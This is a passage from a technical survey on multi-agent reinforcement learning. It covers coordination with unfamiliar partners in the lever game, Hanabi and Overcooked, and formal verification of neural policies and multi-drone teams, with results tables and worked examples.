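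In *zero-shot coordination*, an agent must work with an independently trained partner it has never practised with. The original version of the problem assumes that the partner was also designed to work with strangers. *Ad hoc teamwork* drops that assumption, so the agent's teammates may not have been designed to work with outsiders.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without talking, and they earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

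A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine levers and scores 1 every time. If separate runs settle on random levers among the nine, players from different runs match one time in nine, so they average 0.11. The nine levers have no labels, so strangers cannot single one out. But both can see that the 0.9 lever is different, and each can infer that the other will see this too. If both choose it, they score 0.9. Ordinary self-play never leads to this choice, because 1 is more than 0.9.

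The general calculation is short. If both players choose the 0.9 lever with probability p, and otherwise pick one of the nine at random, their average reward is

0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9,

which is highest at p = 1. The game has only one situation, so unfamiliar states play no part in the failure.

Hu and colleagues' training method, *other-play*, finds the 0.9 lever by maximising

E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as shuffling the nine equal levers. An agent that always pulls "lever three" gains nothing from the habit, because its partner's lever three is usually a different lever.

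The best choice depends on how the unfamiliar partner was trained. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained for ad hoc teamwork with ordinary self-play partners would choose randomly among the nine levers. The 0.9 lever would give it no reward, since none of those partners ever pulls it. An engineer therefore needs to know whether a drone's future partners will also have been trained to work with unfamiliar teammates.

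Other-play also fails when several solutions are equally good but no relabelling turns one into another. Suppose two drones can meet at either of two equally convenient places, a tower or a pond. Their surroundings differ, so swapping them would change the problem, and either choice gets a perfect score under other-play. One training run may choose the tower and another the pond, so drones from different runs can fail to meet. Treutlein and colleagues prove that a shared tie-breaking rule solves the problem as Hu and colleagues formulated it. But they object that zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid agreeing on an arbitrary rule in advance.

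### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints about colour or rank and try to play cards in order, scoring up to 25 points. The five colours are interchangeable, so other-play can shuffle them during training. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and had each pair play 10,000 games.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
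|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card. The card-prediction task, in which agents learned to judge whether their own cards were playable, helped more than other-play did alone. It probably encouraged agents to act on facts about the cards instead of private codes.

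Twenty members of a board-game club then each played one game with an other-play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed. Hu and colleagues treat high cross-play scores as necessary for working with people, and this result suggests that they aren't sufficient.

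### Overcooked

How much co-trained agents lose with new partners depends on the task. In Overcooked, a benchmark used heavily since 2019, two chefs share a kitchen and earn points for delivering soup. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained ordinary self-play agents ten times on each of five kitchen layouts. In Forced Coordination, where the chefs must pass ingredients over a counter, agents scored 200 with their own partners and 10 with new ones. In Asymmetric Advantages, they scored 500 with their own partners and 499 with new ones, presumably because each chef can make soup there without much help.

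The difference between an agent's scores with its own partners and with strangers can mislead when both scores are low. In Forced Coordination, agents from maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), which trains with partners chosen for varied behaviour, scored 38 with their own partners and 43 with strangers. The difference was small, but the agents did poorly with both.

Agents can also come to depend on a familiar layout, as they do on a familiar partner. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents on 100 layouts that none had trained on, and every method that used a single training layout failed. Training across many layouts fixed this but did not remove conventions. In one scene, a chef holding an onion stood just below a pot, and agents from different runs were split between using that pot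 and walking left.

### Larger and smaller teams

Overcooked has only two chefs, so its results don't cover changes in team size. Whether a policy can run at all in a larger team depends on its inputs. A network with one input slot for each of two teammates cannot take input from a third. Designers can add empty slots in advance, or let each agent observe only a fixed number of neighbours, as in the herding experiment. CommNet averages incoming messages and TarMAC takes a weighted sum of them, so both accept any number of senders.

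But a policy that accepts more inputs may still use them badly. Suppose a TarMAC agent trained with three teammates gives one message a score 2 points higher than the others. The softmax that turns scores into weights gives that message e²/(e² + 2), or 79 per cent, of the total weight. With 30 teammates and the same scores, the message gets e²/(e² + 29), or 20 per cent. The rest of the network then receives the useful message mixed with far more irrelevant material than in training. Adding agents causes a related problem when they share a network and are identified by number, because a network trained on numbers 1 to 3 has never received a 4 as input.

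Some performance carries over to larger teams, as it did for RODE's policies and for the hiders in hide-and-seek. But in both cases the extra agents were copies of policies from the same run, so neither result shows how a larger team would work with agents from other runs.

A larger team also has more conventions to disagree about. Kang and colleagues had four agents spread out to four destinations, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Six agents and six destinations would allow 720. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with their own teammates and 77 with unfamiliar partners. The drop is surprisingly large because Kang and colleagues describe the reward as proportional to the number of agents that reach different destinations. Under that rule, agents that each went to a random destination would cover 2.7 of the four on average and earn about two thirds of the maximum reward.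 Either the reward for partial success was less than proportional, or the agents did something worse than choose the same destination, such as getting stuck in situations they had never encountered.

### Swapped, lost and replaced members

The cross-play formula does not test whether agents can swap roles, because it only replaces an agent from position 2 with another agent from position 2. Testing a swap requires a different score, J(π_A², π_A¹), in which partners from the same run exchange positions. If both partners use the same network and an ID number determines their roles, they can swap by exchanging numbers. If they use separate networks, each agent moves to a position where it may never have acted. In Forced Coordination, for example, the chef who has always passed onions would have to cook them.

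A team that loses a member may leave part of its work undone. If one of the three drones crashes halfway through a flight, the other two may keep to their own sectors, because another drone photographed the third sector in every training flight. Training flights that start with fewer drones only partly prepare them for a crash, since a drone with memory may still act as if its lost partner were working. An engineer can test for this problem by stopping one drone at a random moment and measuring how many of its remaining patches the others photograph. A proof that assumed three working drones would not cover this case.

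A competent replacement can still leave a gap in a team if it does the same job as a remaining member. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *PopGen*, using Overcooked and four scripted partners that none of their agents had met. Agents trained against self-play partners never put an onion in a pot. They mostly scooped and served soup, so a partner that didn't cook left them with nothing to serve. With their worst partner, they scored zero. For agents trained with another method, CoMeDi, onion subtasks made up 68 per cent of completed subtasks and scooping soup only 6 per cent. The *PopGen* agents divided their work almost evenly among four subtasks and changed roles according to what their partner was doing.

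### Training with many partners

The most common remedy is to train one agent, the *cooperator*, with a population of partners. It maximises its average return over K fixed partner policies:

(1/K) × Σ J(π, π_k).

Fictitious co-play (FCP) builds the population from self-play runs with different random seeds, and adds copies of each partner saved early and midway through training to represent less skilled players. In Kang and colleagues' tests on the Counter Circuit layout, FCP raised the score with unfamiliar partners from 32 to 107 but lowered the score with familiar ones from 158 to 103.

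Training with more partners does not help if the cooperator cannot tell which convention a partner follows. In the lever game, if the training partners are spread evenly over the nine levers, the cooperator can learn nothing better than guessing. Hu and colleagues also found that population training did not produce high cross-play scores in Hanabi. In the four-destination task, FCP scored 987 in self-play but only 236 with partners it had not trained with.

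Partners may also differ in ways that don't matter. If two chefs only carry onions but take different routes, a measure based on their movements would count them as diverse. Teiletche and colleagues instead had a language model describe different styles of play and write a program for each. Cooperators trained with these partners had the highest average scores in all four test environments. With their worst Overcooked partner, they averaged 31.2, but the standard deviation over five training runs was 44.6, so at least one run must have scored far below the average.

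Training with a population of partners can also make an agent depend on how its designers generated those partners. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that FCP and a related population method performed worse when the procedure for generating partners changed. The partners used in the paper's own method have limits on perception and movement based on human physiology. A planned study with people will test whether agents that do well in cross-play also do well with humans.

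Adding variety in both partners and layouts is harder than adding either alone. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier attempts to do both with standard models did not perform well. Zhang and colleagues got better results by also training the cooperator to predict the next state, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner. In a foraging task with new partners and new goal locations, agents trained on varied layouts alone scored about half as much as theirs. In a study with 73 people on two Overcooked layouts, their agents scored higher than all five alternatives, even though four of those, unlike theirs, had trained on the test layouts.

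### Blocking states

Kang and colleagues create varied partners by making certain states costly. A partner trains with the reward

R̃ = R − α × Σ 1/(‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε),

summed over a small set of blocked states s̃. Here s′ is the state that the team has just reached, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε prevents division by zero. A chef penalised for approaching one passage has to find another way to deliver soup. The cooperator receives the normal reward and is not told which states are blocked. It practises with these partners and with copies of itself. The algorithm increasingly avoids blocking states that the task depends on, such as picking up a plate, because doing so would only produce incompetent partners.

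In the following table, each cell gives the self-play score followed by the cross-play score.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | FCP | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 246 / 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 333 / 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 257 / 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 193 / 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 / 499 | 498 / 479 | 500 / 493 |

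In the four-destination task, state blocking scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play, while no other method exceeded 236 in cross-play. Without the blocked partners, state blocking's cross-play score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38. The comparison may favour state blocking somewhat, because Kang and colleagues tuned its settings for each environment but ran the other methods from their official implementations. They leave open how many states to block in larger teams, which may have more conventions to cover.

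### Working out a partner's strategy during play

A cooperator can also watch its partner and adjust. Ni and colleagues show why training with a population may not teach this. In their toy game, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it with one of four letters. Each Alice has her own code. Bob earns 1 for guessing the number, loses 1 for a wrong guess, and can pass for 0. They play 16 rounds, and the number is revealed after each one. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time and loses 0.5 on average, so a Bob who learns nothing about his partner should always pass. A better Bob passes at first, works out the code from the revealed numbers, and then guesses. Training can settle on a safe general policy, such as always passing, before Bob learns to do this. A single cooperator also made poor use of a growing pool of partners.

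Ni and colleagues group partners by how well they play with each other, train a specialist for each group, and choose among the specialists during play. In Overcooked, the specialists matched or beat a single cooperator in six of seven layouts when agents could see the whole kitchen. In the hardest layout, both approaches improved as the pool of partners grew from 5 to 75, but the specialists improved more.

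A partner may also change strategy partway through an episode. The agents in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* handle this with the Fixed Share algorithm, which keeps some weight on strategies whose recent predictions were poor. If the partner switches only a few times, the algorithm's average prediction loss approaches that of the best sequence of known strategies. This guarantee does not extend to the team's reward.

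Inferring what a partner will do is harder when the partner is out of sight. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained agents to estimate where a hidden partner was and what it would do next. With 12 unfamiliar partners, their agents scored 249.0 in an open layout, compared with 165.5 for the next best method. In the layout with the lowest scores, the figures were 25.4 and 24.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

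All these methods need time to observe the partner. Ni and colleagues' agent has no evidence about its partner at the start of an episode, so it begins with a randomly chosen specialist. A chef can recover from a bad start, but two drones approaching head-on may have only one chance to choose a direction.

### What the best methods still lose

Agents trained with state blocking still scored 32 per cent lower with unfamiliar partners than in self-play in Counter Circuit, and 17 per cent lower in Forced Coordination. These partners were fairly easy to work with because they came from other runs of the same method. Kang and colleagues also tested partners trained with other methods. State blocking again did best, while the scores of most earlier methods dropped considerably.

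Forty participants played one-minute games with the agents, and scores were generally lower than with artificial partners. Teams with a state-blocking agent averaged 2.9 deliveries per game, compared with 1.2 for ordinary self-play. E3T was the best earlier method with people, averaging 2.6 deliveries to FCP's 1.4, although it had scored only 38 in cross-play on Counter Circuit, where FCP scored 107. This comparison is rough because the delivery figures are averages over five layouts and the cross-play scores are from one, but it is another reason not to choose an agent for human teams by its cross-play score alone.

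## How a single neural policy is verified

Tests with unfamiliar partners cover only the partners tested. A proof could also cover untested partners, but neural networks are hard to reason about. Most methods therefore verify one network at a time, and the most mature ones verify only a single decision by that network.

### One decision

Suppose a drone's neural network scores each of its five possible actions, and the drone takes the one with the highest score. A mast stands two metres to the north, and the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.2 metres. An engineer wants to prove that the drone will not fly north for any sensor reading between 1.8 and 2.2 metres.

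*Step-wise verification* needs the network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. Here X contains every reading from 1.8 to 2.2 metres, and Y contains every list of scores in which "north" comes first. The property holds if no x in X gives an f(x) in Y.

Marzari and colleagues describe two ways to check this. The first is to search for an input that violates the property. A solver treats the network as a set of equations and inequalities, adds the requirement that the output be forbidden, and looks for a solution. Any solution is a specific reading that makes the drone fly north, so an engineer can replay it in a simulator. If the solver shows that no solution exists, it has proved the property.

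The second way is to propagate bounds. The verifier pushes the whole of X through the network, layer by layer, and computes an over-approximation R, a set that contains every output the network can produce from X. It usually contains other values too, as a tiny network shows. Let two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between 0 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The output y is therefore the distance between x₁ and x₂, which lies between 0 and 1. The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, tracks only the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so the method bounds each hidden unit between 0 and 1 and their sum between 0 and 2. An output of 2 would require both units to equal 1, which is impossible because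 whenever one is positive the other is 0. The method can't rule this out because it bounds each unit separately.

What the verifier may conclude depends on how R = [0, 2] relates to the forbidden outputs:

| Forbidden outputs | Do they overlap R? | What the bounds show | The truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 2.5 | no | safe | safe |
| above 1.5 | yes | nothing | safe |
| above 0.5 | yes | nothing | unsafe, since x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give 1 |

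The network is certain to be safe if R and Y do not overlap. An overlap is inconclusive, because it may consist entirely of outputs that the network never produces. Marzari and colleagues instead define a test that reports a violation if and only if all of R lies inside Y, which is wrong as a safety check. If outputs above 0.5 are forbidden and R is [0, 2], R does not lie entirely inside Y, so their test would report no violation although the network is unsafe. Their navigation example contains a related error, listing the safe outputs where the definition calls for the unsafe ones. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) state the condition correctly in *Closing the Loop*, for a system that runs over many steps.

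### Splitting the problem and tightening the bounds

A ReLU unit is either on, when it passes its input through, or off, when it returns 0. Once every unit's setting is fixed, the network is a linear function and easy to check. But a network with 300 units that could each be on or off has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of settings. Many combinations are impossible, as in the tiny network, and a good solver rules out large groups at once. Even so, the problem is *NP-hard*, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

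If the bounds over X are inconclusive, a *branch and bound* verifier splits X into smaller regions and bounds each one separately, repeating this until it has proved every region safe or found a real violation. In the tiny network, halving the range of each input gives four regions. Where both inputs are below 0.5, their difference is at most 0.5, so each hidden unit is at most 0.5 and the output is at most 1. Where x₁ is below 0.5 and x₂ is above it, h₁ is 0 and the output is also at most 1. By symmetry, the same bound holds in the other two regions. A single interval calculation over all of X could not prove that the output never exceeds 1.5, but these four calculations do.

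Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. A *linear relaxation* encloses each ReLU between straight lines instead of giving it a fixed range. For an input z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, so

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

This gives the exact maximum without splitting, because the bounds still contain x₁ and x₂, which cancel. The lines are loose elsewhere. When x₁ equals x₂, they allow an output of 1 although the true output is 0. This slack accumulates in a network with many layers.

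Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses such lines. The engineer writes the property as F(x) > 0 for every x in a box. For the drone, F could be the highest score among the other four actions minus the score for "north". The verifier then computes a linear function that never exceeds F:

F(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b.

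The verifier can easily find the smallest value of the right-hand side by setting each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if the coefficient is negative. If that value is above zero, the whole box is safe. Otherwise the verifier splits the box. A graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of boxes at once, which accounts for much of the method's advantage over older solvers.

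The two letters in the name stand for values that the verifier adjusts to tighten the bounds. The α values set the slopes of the lines. When the verifier splits on whether a unit is on or off, the β values carry the effects of that choice into the rest of the calculation. In the tiny network, for example, h₂ must be off if h₁ is on, but a method that bounds each unit separately would still allow h₂ to reach 1.

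### What scales for single decisions

In the tests that Marzari and colleagues report, many tools performed about equally well on a standard aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. On other reinforcement-learning policies, methods that propagate bounds outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew, and α,β-CROWN was among the tools that scaled best.

It is harder to find where a policy fails, which means describing all the inputs in X that lead to a forbidden output. For VCAS, a small collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, which approximates the unsafe region with linear bounds, covered 90.8 per cent of it in 12.8 seconds. RF-ProVe, a probabilistic method, covered 90.5 per cent in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 per cent. On an aircraft task called Dubin's rejoin, PREMAP covered 78.7 per cent in 656 seconds, while RF-ProVe covered 90.1 per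 cent in 66 seconds. An engineer can use such an approximation to see which situations to add to training, but it can't prove safety, because up to a fifth or a quarter of the unsafe inputs may lie outside it.

These are small benchmark policies. Apart from the aircraft tasks, they balance a pole on a cart or land a simulated spacecraft. All are feedforward ReLU networks that choose from a short list of actions, and the tests vary only the sensor noise around single decisions. The results therefore provide little evidence about a policy that processes camera images or uses an hour of flight history.

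### Closing the loop

A drone that never flies towards a mast two metres away can still hit it if it is moving too fast to stop. To rule this out, the verifier has to include the drone's motion. A *neural feedback loop* is a physical system and the network that controls it, treated as one system over time. Akinwande and colleagues write each step as

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (F(xₜ) + B u(xₜ) + ε) δ.

Here xₜ is the physical state, F describes how the state would change without control, and u(xₜ) is the network's command. B determines which variables the command affects, ε is a disturbance of limited size, such as a gust, and δ is the length of the step.

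The verifier starts with a set of initial states. For each later step, it computes a set containing every state the system could be in at that step. The system avoids danger if none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states. To show that the system reaches a goal, the verifier must check that one of the sets lies entirely inside the goal, because if it only overlaps the goal, some trajectories might miss.

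Each set is the starting point for the next, so approximation errors accumulate. Suppose a controller halves a drone's sideways error at every step. An error between 0 and 1 metre falls below a millimetre within ten steps. A verifier that bounds the correction and the error separately places the correction between −0.5 and 0 metres and the error between 0 and 1. Adding the two intervals gives −0.5 to 1. The interval grows by half at every step and is nearly 58 metres wide after ten. The drone is safe, but the separate bounds leave out the fact that a large correction occurs only with a large error.

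The shape of the sets causes a second error. If a verifier stores every set as an upright box, a square that turns by 45 degrees needs a box 1.41 times as wide. Each further turn starts from the previous box, so after eight turns the box is 16 times as wide as the real square, which is back in its original position.

CLIPPER, the tool presented in *Closing the Loop*, reduces the first error by treating the controller and the physics over all steps as one calculation and propagating linear bounds through it. It first runs a quick pass that computes a box for each step. Where that fails, it computes bounds in terms of the initial state, which preserves the links between variables. It can also split the range of a physical variable at an intermediate step. With the same number of splits, splitting at intermediate steps made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial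 states, but took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 verification competition. The property appears to be true in eight of them. The table shows how many seconds CLIPPER and CORA, an established tool with more flexible set shapes, needed to prove it.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 |
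| Stabilising a cart (TORA 1) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | no proof |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no proof | no proof |

CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems, probably because the reachable sets rotate as the vehicle turns and CLIPPER stores them as boxes. Difficulty does not depend only on the number of variables. CLIPPER could not handle docking, which has four variables, but it computed sets for an aircraft with 12 variables over 20 steps in 14.6 seconds, although the property was false. None of the six tools tested could verify a single quadrotor in this setting (last row).

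The successful proofs are also narrow. The proof for the unicycle controller, a network with 500 hidden units, covers ten seconds of driving from a square 0.05 units wide, with initial headings that differ by at most 0.01 radians. Covering one square unit and every heading with regions of that size would take about 250,000 verification runs for a single narrow range of speeds, though larger regions may work where verification is easier. The proofs apply to a discrete-time model of the physics, with one-second steps for the cart, so they do not exclude a violation between steps.

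Longer horizons need a different kind of proof, called a *certificate*, that does not require computing reachable sets. To show that a system settles at a target, one can look for a *Lyapunov function* V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. Li and colleagues show how α,β-CROWN can check the last condition over a whole region by bounding the change in V. For safety, a barrier function marks out an invariant set, which the system cannot leave once inside. Both methods depend on finding a suitable function, and if that function is a neural network, it also needs verifying.

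### Working backward from danger

A verifier can start from the unsafe states and compute which earlier states lead there, instead of following initial states forward. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, distinguish two kinds of backward set, which differ because of disturbances such as wind. For a drone, the *may-reach* set of a mast contains the states from which some gust could push the drone into the mast, while the *must-reach* set of a landing pad contains the states from which the drone will reach the pad regardless of the wind.

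The verifier must approximate the two sets in opposite directions. To prove that a drone avoids the mast, it computes a set that contains the true may-reach set and shows that no initial state lies in the computed set. To prove that the drone reaches the pad, it computes a set contained in the true must-reach set and shows that every initial state lies in the computed set. Approximating in the wrong direction could produce a false proof.

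Backward analysis is usually harder than forward analysis because many different inputs can give a network the same output. The verifier also has to start from the whole region in which the system might operate and narrow it down. FaBRIC therefore analyzes most steps forward and only the last few backward, then checks how the two resulting sets overlap. For the unicycle, it used 47 forward steps and three backward ones.

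On three unicycle controllers of different sizes, forward analysis alone took 1,158 to 2,928 seconds. FaBRIC took 260 to 409 seconds per property, but it needs separate runs to check reaching the goal and avoiding danger, whereas one forward run checks both. With both runs counted, FaBRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast. It took about twice as long as forward analysis on attitude control over ten steps, and about eight times as long on the easy cart problem. Better bounds made more difference than changing the direction of analysis. In the CLIPPER tests, OvertPoly, an earlier forward tool from the same group, took 3,941 seconds on the unicycle, while CLIPPER took 79.

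### Policies with memory

In all these tests, the controller's command depends only on the current state. Many trained agents instead use a *recurrent* network, which carries a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, from one step to the next. For a policy f with current observation o, Marzari and colleagues define a violation as

there is a feasible hidden state h such that f(h, o) is in Y.

A hidden state is *feasible* if some actual history can produce it, but it is difficult to find out which states are feasible. Suppose one number in a drone's memory is high only when the battery is nearly full, and another is high only when the battery is nearly empty. A verifier that allows every combination might find that the drone flies into the mast when both numbers are high. This would be a false alarm, because no flight produces that memory. Recording hidden states during test flights yields only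 feasible states but may miss some, so checking the recorded states alone proves nothing about the rest.

The set of feasible hidden states depends on the policy's weights and on how the environment responds to its actions, so it changes with every retraining. Marzari and colleagues add that describing all the unsafe hidden states exactly would remain intractable even with a perfect test of whether a hidden state is feasible. Transformers process a history of varying length instead of carrying a hidden state. They pose a different problem for verification because their computations, unlike those of ReLU networks, are not piecewise linear.

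One solution is to follow the memory forward from a known starting value. In *unrolling*, the verifier copies the network for every step and analyses the copies as one large network, which grows with the length of the flight. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute sets of hidden states without copying the network. Their method assumes that every hidden state starts at zero, and it tracks which values can arise from the same initial state. This excludes impossible combinations, and the reachable sets are exact.

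Zhang and Xu tested the method on two carts connected by springs, with four physical variables. The controller had eight memory units, and a second recurrent network with four units approximated the physics, so the result applies to that learned model and not directly to the carts. By the fifth step, nine ReLU units could be either on or off, which allows up to 512 combinations. To limit this growth, the method can treat only the most influential units exactly and enclose the others between straight lines, but this makes the resulting sets larger. The test covered about half a second of motion, far less than a forty-minute flight, which has 24,000 steps at ten decisions a second.

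## Why verified agents do not make a verified team

Suppose two drones, A and B, fly toward each other along the same line, A heading north and B heading south. They must not come within one metre of each other. Each can hold its course or move 1.5 metres to its own right or left. They decide at the same moment and have time for only one manoeuvre. An engineer has verified each drone separately, correctly proving that it will safely pass any drone that holds its course.

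Because the drones face each other, A's right is B's left. The table gives the sideways distance between them, in metres, as they pass.

| | B holds its course | B steps right | B steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds its course | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A steps right | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| A steps left | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |

The drones pass safely if both step right or both step left. If one steps right and the other left, they move to the same side and collide. A's proof assumes that B holds its course, so it covers only the first column of the table. B's proof assumes the same of A, so it covers only the first row. But each drone steps aside when it sees another coming, so both assumptions are false when these two meet.

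### What each proof assumes about the partner

Step-wise verification checks one network against a list of forbidden outputs. A collision cannot be listed as a forbidden output, because it depends on how two drones' actions combine. For example, stepping left is safe if the other drone also steps left, but unsafe if it steps right.

The engineer could try to prove that A is safe whatever B does. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example of what the team can lose under this requirement. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever its partner chooses, both must always choose 0. The team then cannot use the safe combination (1, 0), even if it earns the highest reward.

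In the head-on example, the same rule leaves A with no safe action. Stepping right fails if B steps left, stepping left fails if B steps right, and holding course fails if B does too. No policy is safe against every possible partner here, so training cannot produce one.

A proof about drone A must therefore include an assumption about its partner. The engineer could analyse A with its training partner. If both learned to step right, the proof succeeds, but it no longer applies once either drone is retrained or replaced. Agents from separate training runs often follow different conventions. If the proof instead assumed only that the partner holds its course or steps right, it would apply to any new partner that does so. Assume-guarantee contracts build on this idea.

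Analyses of realistic systems also make assumptions of this kind. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) studies a neural version of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 networks choose among five instructions, from a strong left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran assumed that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, that the sensors are perfect, and that the controlled aircraft follows every instruction immediately. They found collisions even under these favourable conditions. They could guarantee safety only for a version that rounds its inputs, and only with tighter limits on the controlled aircraft's speed.

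Bak and Tran note that the real system would also have to cope with intruders that manoeuvre. Their model does not cover what happens when two aircraft that both carry the system meet, since either might turn.

### Larger teams and shared networks

Verifying all the drones together would remove the need to guess what the partner does, but the number of cases grows quickly with the number of drones. If S₁ is the set of states one drone can be in, N drones have |S₁|ᴺ joint states. Suppose a coarse model gives each drone 1,000 positions, four headings and five speeds, for a total of 20,000 states. Two drones then have 400 million joint states, three have 8 trillion, and six have about 6 × 10²⁵. With five actions each, six drones also have 15,625 joint actions in every state. If the policies have memory, the joint state must also include every drone's hidden state.

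A verifier can sometimes avoid checking every joint state. Bak and Tran needed only the relative positions and headings of the two aircraft, so they could fix the intruder at one point and have it fly east. Checking drones in pairs also helps, since six drones form only 15 pairs. But neither shortcut stops the number of joint states from growing with team size when a property or a policy depends on the whole team.

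Teams that share one network have a different problem because the copies make the same mistakes. Sharing does help in the head-on example, where two copies that both see a drone straight ahead will choose the same side and pass. But suppose each drone fails to detect an oncoming drone in one encounter in a thousand and holds its course. If the failures are independent, both drones fail together once in a million encounters. If both run the same network and receive the same misleading observation, they may fail together once in a thousand, in which case multiplying the separate failure rates would underestimate the risk a thousandfold.

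### What the complexity results cover

Two well-known results show that finding a good team strategy can be extremely hard, but checking a team that has already been trained is a different problem.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, asked whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy that earns at least a stated expected reward within a fixed number of steps. They proved that this question is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, provided the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if the solution is exponentially long. A NEXP-complete problem is as hard as any in that class, so no algorithm can always solve it in polynomial time, and the best algorithms probably need doubly exponential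 time in the worst case. For a single agent that sees the full state, an algorithm can answer the same question in polynomial time.

Their proof shows why limited views make planning so hard. It uses the puzzle of filling a large grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. Each of two agents sees one randomly chosen position and names a tile for it, without knowing which position the other agent saw. To be sure of avoiding a penalty, both must store the same valid tiling of the entire grid in their policies. The environment needs only 40 steps to pick the two positions from a grid of about a million squares, so a short task can require an enormous policy. As in the head-on example, the agents have to agree in advance because neither can see what the other is responding to.

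The second result concerns alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a language for stating what a group of agents can bring about whatever the other agents do. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) considers agents that see only part of the state and remember everything they have seen. It proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a group of such agents has a strategy that guarantees a given outcome. For any computer program, the proof constructs a three-agent game in which two agents can avoid an error state forever exactly when the program never halts. An algorithm that could solve every such game could therefore decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

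This result depends on both the limited views and the unlimited memory. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) reports that the corresponding ATL problem takes polynomial time if every agent sees the full state history. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that the problem is also solvable in some cases with limited views, such as when the agents can be ranked so that each observes everything the next one observes. Planning also gets easier if the agents interfere less with each other. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) reports that planning is NP-complete, a probably much easier class than NEXP, if no agent's actions affect another's movements or observations and the agents' observations together reveal the full state.

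A trained team's policies are fixed. If they have finite memory and the environment has finitely many states, the team and environment form an ordinary transition system, and a verifier can in principle search every reachable state. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates finding a simple rule-based strategy, which is computationally demanding, from checking a memoryless one, which is comparatively easy. The obstacles to verifying a trained team are therefore the size of the joint state space and the difficulty of analysing neural networks, rather than the undecidability result. The hardness results still matter if a team fails its check and the engineer wants to know whether any safe team exists.

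### Estimating violations from feasible memories

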